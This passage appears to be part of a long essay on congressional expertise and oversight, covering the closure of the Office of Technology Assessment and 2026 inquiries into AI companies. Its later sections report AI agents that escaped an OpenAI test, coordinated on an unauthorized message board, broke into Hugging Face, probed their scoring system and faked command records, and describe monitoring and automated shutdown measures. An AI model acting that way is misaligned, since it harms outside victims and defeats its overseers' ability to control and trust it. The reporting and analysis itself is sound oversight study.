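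OTA's critics argued mainly in 1995 that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own spending, conceded that OTA had "good, solid professionals" but said that the Congressional Research Service and GAO could do the same work. The Senate Republican Policy Committee made a similar claim, which *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* compares to objections raised before OTA existed. OTA replied that GAO mainly evaluated existing programs and the Research Service gave quick answers, while its own analysis was deeper and more technical. OTA had an obvious interest in drawing this distinction, but the Senate's appropriations committee also thought the bodies were very different, and warned that merging OTA into the Research Service would substantially harm the Research Service.

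Critics also complained that OTA was slow. A report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many had arrived well after Congress had decided. Slowness is a serious fault in an adviser, but it matters less for oversight, because a committee can still use a report on a program it approved years earlier.

The most damaging charge was bias. OTA had published a skeptical study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of putting the goal of discrediting the plan ahead of objective analysis. The foundation also praised OTA's independence and said its quality controls seemed as careful as those of Congress's other support agencies. Representative Rush Holt later defended the study, saying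 OTA reported that the technology "wouldn't work as claimed" because that was what it had concluded.

OTA's defenders argued that members would not know what to ask without it. Senator Daniel Inouye asked how many of his colleagues could absorb highly scientific information and "identify the relevant questions that need to be addressed". Representative Henry Hyde supported a compromise that would have moved OTA's work to the Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million, but Congress closed the office.

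### Attempts to replace it

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. Many of the remaining doubts come from conservatives. They question whether OTA's model worked and worry about its political baggage, according to the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress*.

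GAO took over some of OTA's work. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial, which produced a report on using fingerprints and other biometric data at the border. Congress was slow to expand the program. In 2004 the House rejected a proposal to give GAO $30 million for a technology center, and the Senate's appropriations committee said GAO should do only assessments that the leaders of both chambers supported. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 assessments, compared with OTA's 750 documents. OTA's total includes workshop proceedings and short memoranda, so the comparison exaggerates the loss, but the difference is still very large.

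In 2019 GAO set up a bigger science and technology team, at Congress's direction, and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140. The same year the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had commissioned to study the problem, recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service. It also proposed a new office to help committees recruit science advisers, because a report is of little use to a committee if no one there can understand it. The academy did not evaluate reopening OTA. One of its panel members explained that Congress had chosen not to reopen the office for 25 years, so he doubted that a revived one would keep congressional support.

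### How many people are left?

House committees lost more than a third of their staff in 1995, the year the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) and *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) count committee staff from each chamber's telephone directories.

| Year | House committee staff | Senate committee staff |
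|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,891 | 1,084 |
| 1994 | 1,947 | 1,094 |
| 1995 | 1,258 | 915 |
| Latest | 1,170 (2023) | 1,194 (2022) |

The Senate eventually made up its losses, but the House did not. Directories can miss people or list those who have left, so small changes mean little, but such errors could hardly explain a fall of 689 in one year.

Other parts of the House grew between 1977 and 2023. Members' personal offices went up slightly, from about 6,560 staff to 6,680, and party leaders' staff roughly tripled. Petersen suggests that the House may have moved from collective work such as oversight towards individual work such as helping constituents. This fits Zegart's argument that members put their effort where voters will notice it.

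The support agencies have shrunk too. The National Academy of Public Administration found that both GAO and the Congressional Research Service had lost staff over 35 years. GAO expects to have 3,210 staff in the 2027 fiscal year, 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. Its budget has barely changed since then, so rising costs have forced it to cut staff.

Nearly 200 people left GAO after a fight over its funding in 2025, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*. GAO's acting head told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that its information technology group was among the worst affected, and that GAO might take longer to start work for Congress. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that a bill from November 2026 would give GAO nearly 6 percent more than in fiscal 2026. GAO had requested about the same increase,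 5.9 percent, and had said it would have to shrink even if it received that amount.

### Whom do committees hear from?

A committee with fewer experts of its own has to learn more from outsiders, but it also needs staff to find them. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Of the witnesses whose affiliation was known, 25 percent were federal officials, 15 percent came from companies and trade associations, and only 8 percent came from universities and think tanks.

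The chair has the final say over most witness invitations, and the choice depends partly on the hearing's purpose. In the House, committees exploring a subject without a bill invited relatively more officials and researchers, whose testimony tends to contain more analysis. Once they had a bill, they invited relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups, who could tell them how the people affected would react. A chair who has committed himself to a bill may no longer want to hear expert doubts about it, or he may have heard the experts already and now want to know whether the bill can pass.

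Committees also called fewer officials when the president belonged to the other party. Officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, and researchers' share rose by about 2 points. The fall was concentrated in subjects the president had emphasized in State of the Union speeches. These committees seem to have distrusted the administration's experts and looked for others, which is a sensible response to a biased source. In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban and colleagues argue more generally that close competition between the parties shapes what legislators learn and gives party leaders and interest groups more control over it.

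Ban and colleagues compared the House committees that had used OTA most, Energy and Commerce and Science, with the other House committees. After OTA closed in 1995, the two committees' share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by about 1.8 percentage points relative to the other committees, or at least 24 percent of the earlier average of 7.3 percent. This gap, which persisted in the following years, suggests that the two committees lost something important when OTA closed.

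Ban and colleagues suggest that OTA's staff had helped committees find suitable experts and judge between them, and that without OTA, committees had too few aides to do this themselves. If so, cutting internal expertise also reduces the supply of outside expertise, even though committees then need it more.

Every committee lost staff and gained a Republican chair in 1995, so the comparison removes any effect those changes had on all committees equally. But the affected group had only two committees, so the result could also reflect something peculiar to them, such as new chairs with less interest in academic testimony. The tests also cover only hearings on legislation, and staff may choose witnesses differently for oversight hearings.

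### Thrift, party and the search for problems

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, political scientists whom Ban and colleagues cite, see support agencies as part of how Congress finds problems that need its attention. In their view, a Congress that cuts these agencies is reducing its search for problems. Baumgartner and Lee Drutman called the 1995 cuts a "congressional lobotomy".

Cutting expert staff could appeal to legislators who want a smaller government. Each problem Congress discovers is a possible argument for a new program or rule, so these legislators may expect less searching to lead to less spending. They need not want to hide any particular fact, but they would be declining information because of what others might do with it, which is close to willful ignorance about problems in general. This explanation is less convincing for cuts to bodies such as GAO, which often finds waste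 and so gives the same legislators reasons to cut programs.

The legislators responsible usually say they are saving money. When a House subcommittee proposed deep cuts to GAO and the Library of Congress, which contains the Congressional Research Service, its chairman, David Valadao, said Congress should "lead by example", according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). Saving money was plausibly part of the motive in 1995 too, since the new majority had promised to shrink the government and cut its own committees' staff. But the compromise Hyde supported would have saved $7 million of OTA's $22 million annual budget. Closing the office saved only another $15 million a year, and Congress lost the work OTA did.

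Thrift explains the 2025 proposal even less well. The full House Appropriations Committee approved a bill of about $5 billion for Congress and its agencies, 5 percent less than before, according to the Latin Times (2025). The bill would have cut GAO's budget from $819 million to $415 million. The 5 percent reduction implies a total saving of roughly $260 million, but GAO alone would have lost about $404 million, so other parts of the bill must have grown. FedScoop's lower figure of a 40 percent cut leads to the same conclusion. GAO also estimates that it saved the government an average of $123 for every dollar it cost over six years, according to MeriTalk's *House panel votes to slash GAO budget Democrats cry foul*. Even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, GAO would still save more than it costs.

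Partisanship fits the proposal better. GAO had about 40 open investigations of the Trump administration, and the president's party controlled the committee. Democrats blamed the White House's influence. A legislator who cuts GAO's budget because he expects its findings to be accurate and embarrassing is choosing not to know, but one who sincerely believes that GAO is biased against his party is rejecting a source he considers unreliable. Some of OTA's critics evidently believed that its work on missile defense was biased in this way.

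### Unable to ask, or unable by choice?

A committee without experts may not be able to get technical information easily, in which case it does not meet one of the four conditions for willful ignorance. On its own, that condition would excuse a legislature that had dismissed its experts to avoid hearing from them. It therefore also matters why the information became hard to get, and Congress is usually responsible for that because it writes its own budget.

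Legislators who only want to save money should accept a cheaper way to keep the function. In 1995 Congress turned one down, which suggests that saving money was not its only motive. This does not show that members wanted to be ignorant, because a member who thought OTA's analysts were biased would not have wanted them at $15 million either. But that member should have wanted better analysts somewhere else. Congress took six years to ask GAO for a small trial and about eighteen more to build a substantial team there. That is slow, but a legislature determined to stay ignorant would not have built the team.

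Responsibility also changes over time. Few of the members now struggling to understand a technical subject voted to close OTA, and some who took part in that vote opposed the closure. Newer members are not to blame for creating the shortage. But they vote on Congress's budget every year, so the shortage excuses them less the longer they leave it in place.

The 2025 proposal is a stronger case of arranged inability than the closure of OTA, because GAO was investigating the president of the majority's own party and the proposed cut to its budget was larger than the bill's total savings. Congress instead kept GAO's budget roughly flat. Showing that the proposal's supporters wanted to avoid GAO's findings would require something like a memo or a remark that tied the cut to a particular investigation.

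## What have legislators asked AI developers, and what came back?

A legislature with few experts of its own can still ask a company what it knows. Members of Congress did this repeatedly in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. OpenAI gave them some information, much of it already public, but not the attack logs. Most of the members who pressed for more were in the minority party and could not compel anyone to answer.

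### What only the developer can see

Outside researchers can test publicly available models more easily than models a developer uses only internally, and the main attacker in July was an internal model. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the report of 26 August in which OpenAI calls this model IM1 and says it is about as capable as one it has released.

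According to that report, the agents first posted on an unauthorized message board on 12 May and gained access to the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board in late May, but the company says it did not understand the implications. Its security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and on 20 July connected it to the break-in, which Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July.

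The public therefore first heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. Fire-alarm oversight worked in this case because the company could tell someone had broken in. But by then the agents had been using their message board for two months, and if they had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, no outsider would have had anything to complain about.

In May, even OpenAI had not grasped why the message board mattered, so legislators were not willfully ignorant of it. Once the company had investigated, it had findings they could ask for. The "evidence dilemma" is a weaker excuse for waiting when the evidence is in a company's files, because legislators can request it. If they don't, the company decides how much of it they see.

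### The hearings of 2023 and 2024

Senators had questioned developers in person well before the attack. In 2023 and 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six "Oversight of AI" hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped their statements, mostly passages of about three lines, by theme.

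She found that senators adopted three assumptions that industry witnesses often expressed: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values.

Senators sometimes dropped the qualifications that witnesses had included. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the first hearing that his company hoped to build tools that would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned both among AI's "enormously productive uses". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated that AI with general human abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach notes that Russell did not explain at the hearing how he reached that figure.

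Leach argues that these assumptions left much unexamined, including AI's energy use, discrimination by existing systems, and who would receive the benefits. Senators also gave little thought to slowing development. Blumenthal said he did not think a pause was "going to happen". He knew that experts had called for one, and two of the call's signatories, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, testified at the same hearing. He had heard the idea and thought it unrealistic, so he was not willfully ignorant of it.

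Leach's list of witnesses does not quite support her further claim that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". She labels eight of the 21 only as industry. Five others have a mixed label or used to work in the industry, and the remaining eight came from universities, the media and a state government.

Even so, 11 of the 21 witnesses came from companies and trade associations, three of them in the media. That is a far larger share than Ban and colleagues found for congressional hearings in general. Federal officials outnumber industry witnesses in Congress overall, but none testified here, probably because no federal agency had the job of inspecting developers' models. Senators who wanted to know about a company's internal tests could ask the company, its former employees, or professors, most of whom had no access to the tests.

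Leach's method can't show how often senators challenged what they heard, because she looked for assumptions that served the industry, chose the passages herself, and did not count the exchanges in which someone disagreed. She also studied statements rather than questions, so her analysis doesn't show which questions senators asked or which went unanswered.

The subcommittee devoted its last hearing to insiders' perspectives, and its witnesses included a former member of OpenAI's technical staff. A panel that wanted to avoid unwelcome facts would probably not have invited him. The senators seem to have lacked the ability to evaluate information more than the willingness to hear it, because those who couldn't check a claim about AI tended to repeat it.

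### Twenty-three questions

After the July attack, members of Congress put detailed questions to OpenAI in writing. The table lists the main requests.

| Sent in 2026 | From | Questions | Due | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | 29 House Democrats | 23, plus the logs | 24 August | Partial reply on 31 August, without the logs |
| 2 September | Representative Casar | Those still unanswered | 15 September | None known |
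| 9 September | Senator Blumenthal | 7 | 24 September | None known |
| 9 September | Senator Hawley | 16, plus documents | 1 October | A statement to the press |
| 29 October | 20 House Democrats | 11 sets | 13 November | None known |

A company can answer a legislator privately, so "none known" does not prove that OpenAI sent nothing.

House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman even earlier, on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. The 10 August letter, which Representative Casar's office (2026) published, asked for far more, with 23 questions containing 33 lettered parts in total. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Doris Matsui of California led the signers.

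Some of the questions had simple factual answers, such as when the test began and when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. The members also asked about the company's conduct more widely, including how often in the past year a model used inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorized boundary, how many of those events the company had disclosed, and whether anyone had warned OpenAI about such an incident. The last question was "What does OpenAI still not know about the Hugging Face incident?" This is a good question for an overseer who depends on the company, because an honest answer would show where the company's own account is weak.

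OpenAI's reply arrived a week late. According to Casar (2026), the company referred the members to a conference talk, a blog post, an outside assessment and technical reports by two other companies. It also said that its engineers were building automated shutdown systems. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that OpenAI had already described this work publicly. For now, an automated alert goes to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

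By this point OpenAI had acknowledged the attack on 21 July, added details on 28 July, reported on incidents in tests by outside evaluators on 4 August, and issued its long report on 26 August. A company can reasonably refer a legislator to a published report that overlaps with her questions. The reply was inadequate only where the published material did not answer the questions.

Casar wrote back on 2 September with nine examples of questions that were still open. They differ in what they suggest about the company:

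- **Facts OpenAI must have had.** These were the exact task and scoring incentives it gave the models, how it had classified the models under its own safety policy, and whether it had shared information with law enforcement or another government agency.
- **Facts it may have had only in part.** Casar wanted to know how many times models had reached the internet without permission, how often models had acted outside their boundaries in the past year, and in which earlier tests monitoring had reportedly been disconnected. He also asked what had become of the credentials and data the models took, and whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorized action.
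- **A promise.** He asked whether OpenAI would guarantee that nothing similar happened again, and whether it would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it had the necessary guardrails.

The company's silence on the first group is the best evidence of refusal. The second group is less clear, because a company that failed to notice an attack for days may not have an accurate count of smaller incidents. But it could have given the count it had and explained how reliable it was. Casar noted that the company mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote to its reply but did not describe them or say how many there were.

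OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for withholding the logs. The members had asked it to release them publicly, and a detailed record of how the agents escaped could help attackers or expose other companies' data. A committee could have offered to read the logs in private, but Casar and the other signers weren't acting for one, which made that offer harder for them to make.

Anthropic, a rival developer, had disclosed on 30 July that its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in three incidents. According to MeriTalk, 23 members signed a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the same day as the letter to OpenAI. Anthropic also replied without releasing its logs. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published by his office, Representative Casar complains that the company did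 not fully answer a majority of the questions. He considered the most notable omission to be the number of times in the past year that a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorized container.

According to Casar, neither company said how often its internal models had broken out. This was one of the most useful questions the members asked, because outsiders have almost no way to find out the answer.

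### A request to the Speaker

Casar and his colleagues also sought hearings. On 10 August, 19 House members asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to work with committees to immediately schedule public hearings with Altman and Amodei. They wanted the chief executives to testify under oath. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that the decision belonged to Johnson and the Republican chairs.

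In this case, the signers lacked power. They knew what they wanted to ask, whom to ask, and who could arrange it. Saying that "Congress" did not want to know what had happened would be unfair to them, though their own letter said that Congress had "so far completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI development.

Johnson had the power they lacked, and his motive is harder to judge. He had met Altman in June, called the meeting very good and productive, and described a "light touch" framework for AI. He may have thought that the companies' reports would be enough, or that other business was more urgent. Or he may have expected hearings to build support for rules he opposed, as Feinstein found that some committees do. In that case he would not have wanted the information, which is a condition of willful ignorance. His spokesman did not respond to MeriTalk's requests for comment in August,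 but that does not show which explanation is right, or even that Johnson had decided against hearings.

### Six days of supervised access

OpenAI did let some outsiders look at its records. Three researchers spent six days at the company, two from METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the work.

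They found that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to understand the system that scored their performance. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had faked a record of the commands it ran, although METR described the faking as small in scale.

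Casar objected, "Providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release." He also objected that the investigators could not see everything the models had produced, could investigate only 26 June to 13 July, and could not rule out errors in their own AI-assisted analysis.

His complaint about the dates is strong. The message board began on 12 May, 62 days before the access period ended on 13 July, but the investigators could look at only the last 18 days. According to MeriTalk, they mainly examined the last seven. The agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems also continued after the access period ended. Senator Josh Hawley wrote that the investigators could not query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity.

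The time was also short for the amount of material. Three people working for six days would each have had to read nearly 4,000 messages and files a day just to cover the board. They had to rely on AI help and told readers that this could have introduced mistakes.

Casar's objection is weaker as an argument against the investigators themselves. He called them "hand-picked", but in the same letter he used the outside assessment and other published reports to argue that the attack was "far larger" than OpenAI's first disclosures had suggested. Investigators who favored OpenAI would have given him less support for that argument.

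METR and Redwood were therefore only partly independent. They could reach and publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI controlled which records they saw and for how long. Legislators can trust such an assessment more on what happened during the period it covers than on whether the same thing happened at other times. METR listed the possibility of "a broader pattern" as an open question.

### What two senators asked

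Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the outside assessment. His letter of 9 September cites a *New York Times* report that the company dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. That is shorter than the period Casar gives, perhaps because the investigators concentrated on the final week. Blumenthal also cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June and had taken steps to cut off access. Blumenthal asked when the company learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed those incidents.

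Blumenthal's letter is far more critical of a developer than the remarks Leach quotes from him at the earlier hearings. He now had better sources. The letter's six footnotes cite METR's assessment, a newspaper, the researchers' website, an online forum, and posts by two AI researchers, but no official OpenAI document. He could ask about the German website only because outsiders had found it.

But Blumenthal was in the minority and could not compel OpenAI to answer. The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records* reports that major companies had ignored investigations over the previous two years or failed to provide documents for them. In November, Blumenthal warned companies in a separate inquiry that they might face subpoenas in January, when his party takes control.

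Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was better placed because he chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that he was opening an investigation and had given OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and provide a wide range of documents. He asked about every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model in the attack.

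Hawley's central charge was that OpenAI knew its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. The outside assessment does not establish this, because it did not determine when OpenAI learned of the behavior. OpenAI's own report gives the charge more support. A team saw an agent misusing the message board in late May, and tests resumed in July after the company had rebuilt the affected service. Casar adds that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. But the company says it did not understand the implications in May, and an alert doesn't show that anyone understood it. Emails and meeting notes from those weeks could settle what OpenAI knew, so Hawley's request for documents was at least as important as his questions.

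OpenAI responded publicly through a spokesman, Nate Evans, who said in Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had conducted "an extensive investigation and published a detailed report". This was true, but Hawley was asking for information he had not found in the report. No fuller answer to him seems to have become public, so it isn't yet clear whether OpenAI refused his request.

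Another senator, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess its models. That would help with a different problem, which is that a Senate office might not have anyone who could understand the raw logs.

### Was Hawley's inquiry serious?

Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) calls Hawley's investigation "a mild concession" to growing opposition to the AI industry. It argues that OpenAI is unlikely to comply, given how it treated the House members, and that most proposed AI laws have not even had a committee vote. The article says OpenAI eventually provided some of the logs the House members wanted, whereas Casar says the company failed to release them. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

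The magazine is right to doubt that the investigation will lead to regulation, but a sincere inquiry can still produce no law. There is some good evidence that Hawley wanted to know what had happened.

He held a hearing three weeks after sending his letter. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, testified, so the subcommittee heard from someone outside the company it was investigating. Painter told senators that agents often do too much too quickly for humans to supervise them closely, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents and how well safeguards work.

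Hawley also had less partisan reason to investigate than the Democrats did. His support for strict liability put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, which preferred voluntary commitments. He had demanded documents from OpenAI before. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025) describes a request he made the previous September about ChatGPT's risks to children and teenagers, two days after parents testified about them.

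On the other hand, the hearing took place on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's answers were due. Unless the company replied early, senators held it without the information they had asked for. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley had outlined a bill in a newspaper the day before the hearing. It would make companies liable for harm caused by agents they designed recklessly. Hawley repeatedly returned to the idea during the hearing, which ended without agreement on what to do next. He seems to have chosen his remedy before he had all the facts, and to have used the hearing partly to promote it.

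That does not make the inquiry a sham, because a legislator can propose a general rule about liability without knowing exactly who at OpenAI ignored which alert. But it does mean he needed the answers less, so he had less reason to fight for them.

A better test is what he did if OpenAI's answers were late or incomplete. As a subcommittee chair, he probably needed the ranking member's consent or a vote to issue a subpoena, but Democrats on the panel also wanted more disclosure, so he might well have got approval. Republican-led committees were sometimes willing to compel witnesses. In December another one approved a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, to be used if he failed to appear, according to WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

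I think Mother Jones underrates Hawley's curiosity, but it may be right about his persistence. Nothing about his investigation suggests he preferred not to know. He asked for the most damaging information and publicly complained about what was missing. If OpenAI did not comply and he let the matter drop, the best explanation is that other goals mattered more to him, which would be an ordinary failure of oversight rather than willful ignorance.

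### Warnings that OpenAI did not mention

The letter of 29 October shows why a legislator can't judge a company's reply only by reading it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats, again led by Casar, accused OpenAI of leaving employees' warnings out of its August reply. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had told executives, months before the attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

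The members had asked, in the sixth of their 23 questions, whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that it was at risk of such an incident, and how it had responded. They say that the reply of 31 August did not mention the employees' warnings.

If the newspaper's account is right and the people who wrote the reply knew about the warnings, the omission belongs under refusal or deception. But it may have been innocent. They may not have heard about the warnings, or may have thought that a complaint about monitoring was not a warning about a break-in. The second explanation is weak, because the members had asked about poor monitoring.

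Casar's list of open questions on 2 September did not include the warnings. He could hardly have noticed that the reply omitted them, since nothing in it indicated that they existed. The members learned of them because of reporters' work. Senators had earlier raised a related question in a letter from Senator Schatz's office, apparently from July 2024, when they asked whether OpenAI's employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity practices.

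The October letter was also about three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, reportedly after checking their personal phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages in chats with a researcher then at Redwood, which had taken part in the outside assessment. According to OpenAI, the three had violated company policy on handling sensitive material, and it did not dismiss them for speaking up about safety. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The members asked what the three had shared and with whom, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

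Legislators had been relying on people like these. Blumenthal's September letter cited a public post by one of the three in a passage about OpenAI's newest model being harder to monitor. Nothing suggests that OpenAI fired him for that. But other employees may now be more cautious about talking to outsiders, even about things that aren't confidential, which would make legislators depend even more on what the company chooses to publish. On the day of the October letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance in a replay of the July incident. That may be good news about its safeguards, but it doesn't answer any of the members' questions about the firings.

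### A subpoena from California

OpenAI received a subpoena on 1 October from a state law enforcement official rather than a legislator. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announces that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded more information about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. He had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack the month before.

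Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, were also seeking information from OpenAI about the attack. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

A legislator who stayed silent after 1 October could therefore say that other bodies were already investigating. This defense is reasonable, because Bonta could demand documents that Casar could only request. But investigators deciding whether a company broke the law have different aims from legislators deciding whether the law is adequate. They may keep their findings confidential for years and may have no interest in a warning that executives were legally free to ignore. Bonta's announcement gave no date for any findings and did not promise to share them with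 Congress. A legislator waiting for his results should at least ask whether she will see them.

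## Does it matter who controls the committee?

Who controls a committee matters a lot when it oversees government agencies. House committees investigate the executive branch more when the president's opponents run them. The effect is much less clear for companies, which don't belong to a party. Congress will soon provide some evidence, because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Most of the members who wrote to OpenAI that summer without the power to compel an answer were Democrats, and their party takes over subpoena power on 3 January 2027.

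### Investigations under divided government

Government is divided when the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress. In *divided government matters* (Big Sky Politics, 2010), the political scientist David Parker writes that David Mayhew argued in 1991 that divided government did not lead to more high-profile investigations of the executive branch. Parker and Matthew Dull tested this in "Divided We Quarrel" (2009), using congressional investigations from 1947 to 2004. They measured each investigation's length in days and its intensity by the number of pages Congress published.

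LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014) summarizes Parker and Dull's results. Investigations were more frequent and longer under divided government, but only in the House, not the Senate. They were more intense when the parties in Congress were further apart, and Congress started fewer when the president was popular. Parker adds that investigations rose sharply again when divided government returned with the Congress that began in 2007, after the period he and Dull had studied.

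Mayhew could still be right about the biggest scandals. Any committee may have to respond to a story that dominates the news, while the chair can choose whether to look into a smaller matter.

Kriner and Schwartz (2008) also found a link between party conflict and investigations. *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* groups their results with Parker and Dull's, and says the link depends on party strength and on differences between the two chambers' rules. Those rules could explain why the Senate looks different, since few of its chairs can issue a subpoena alone.

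Over a longer period, too, committees investigated the executive branch more aggressively when the president and the House majority came from different parties. Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight* cites work on this pattern in inquiries from 1898 to 2014, the years that Kriner and Schickler cover in *Investigating the President* (2016). Congressional staff have described the same pattern in interviews.

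Congressional committees have sometimes investigated a president of their own party. In the 1960s a Democratic Senate committee examined President Johnson's military interventions in the Dominican Republic and Vietnam. But Good Authority, a political science site, argues that once the parties are deeply polarized, members of the president's party have almost no incentive to investigate him, because they mostly agree with his policies and their reelection depends on his standing.

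These studies share a weakness. Voters may divide the government because of a scandal, in which case the misconduct causes both the change of control and the investigations, and the studies overstate the effect of rivalry. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* partly avoids this problem by using the Seventeenth Amendment of 1913, which let voters elect senators directly but didn't change how House members were elected. After the amendment, the Senate became much more likely to investigate during divided government. Rivalry therefore seems to lead to investigations partly because legislators answer to voters, which may be why it has less effect on oversight of subjects that voters can't see, such as intelligence.

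Unified government can also bring more oversight. MacDonald and McGrath find bursts of it in the first session after one party takes over both Congress and the presidency. Partisan rivalry still drives this oversight, because committees review the previous administration's decisions in order to reverse them.

More investigations are not necessarily better ones. Paul Light studied the 100 most significant congressional and presidential investigations of executive branch failures between 1945 and 2012. He concludes in a 2016 Brookings paper that divided government doesn't hinder good investigations and isn't the main source of bad ones, and that other factors predict quality better. In Brookings' *How the House should investigate the Trump administration*, he judges that only 5 of the 31 House investigations on his list had very significant effects.

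### Can one believe a hostile committee?

A chair who opposes the president has a reason to want bad news about the administration, because an investigation can lower the president's approval rating, which weakens him in his other fights with Congress. But the same chair may not want to hear that nothing went wrong.

The House select committee on the 2012 attack in Benghazi, Libya, is a well-known example. Lowande and Peck note that Democrats and Republicans fought over the intentions of those taking part in the investigation. In September 2015 Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican majority leader, said on television that the committee had helped to lower Hillary Clinton's poll numbers. He gained nothing by admitting this, so it is good evidence that at least some Republicans had a partisan motive. Yet the committee's requests for records also helped to reveal to the public that Clinton had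 used a private email account for official business.

An invented example shows how to weigh such a committee's conclusions. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an agency broke the law. A hostile committee alleges a violation in 80 percent of cases where one occurred and 20 percent of cases where none did. A friendly committee does so in 20 percent and 2 percent of those cases, respectively. The table gives the chance that the agency broke the law, given each possible conclusion.

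| Committee | If it alleges misconduct | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 63% | 10% |
| Friendly | 81% | 26% |

When a friendly committee finds nothing, the chance of misconduct falls only from 30 to 26 percent. It is much more reassuring when a hostile committee finds nothing. The friendly committee's accusations are the most believable, but it makes them in only a fifth of the cases where misconduct occurred. A change from friendly to hostile control therefore exposes more misconduct but also leads to more false accusations.

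### Do the findings apply to companies?

The studies count investigations of the executive branch, so they don't directly show what happens when a committee oversees a company. A chair who embarrasses an opposing president's appointees helps her party in the next election. She gains less by embarrassing an AI developer, unless voters connect the developer with the president.

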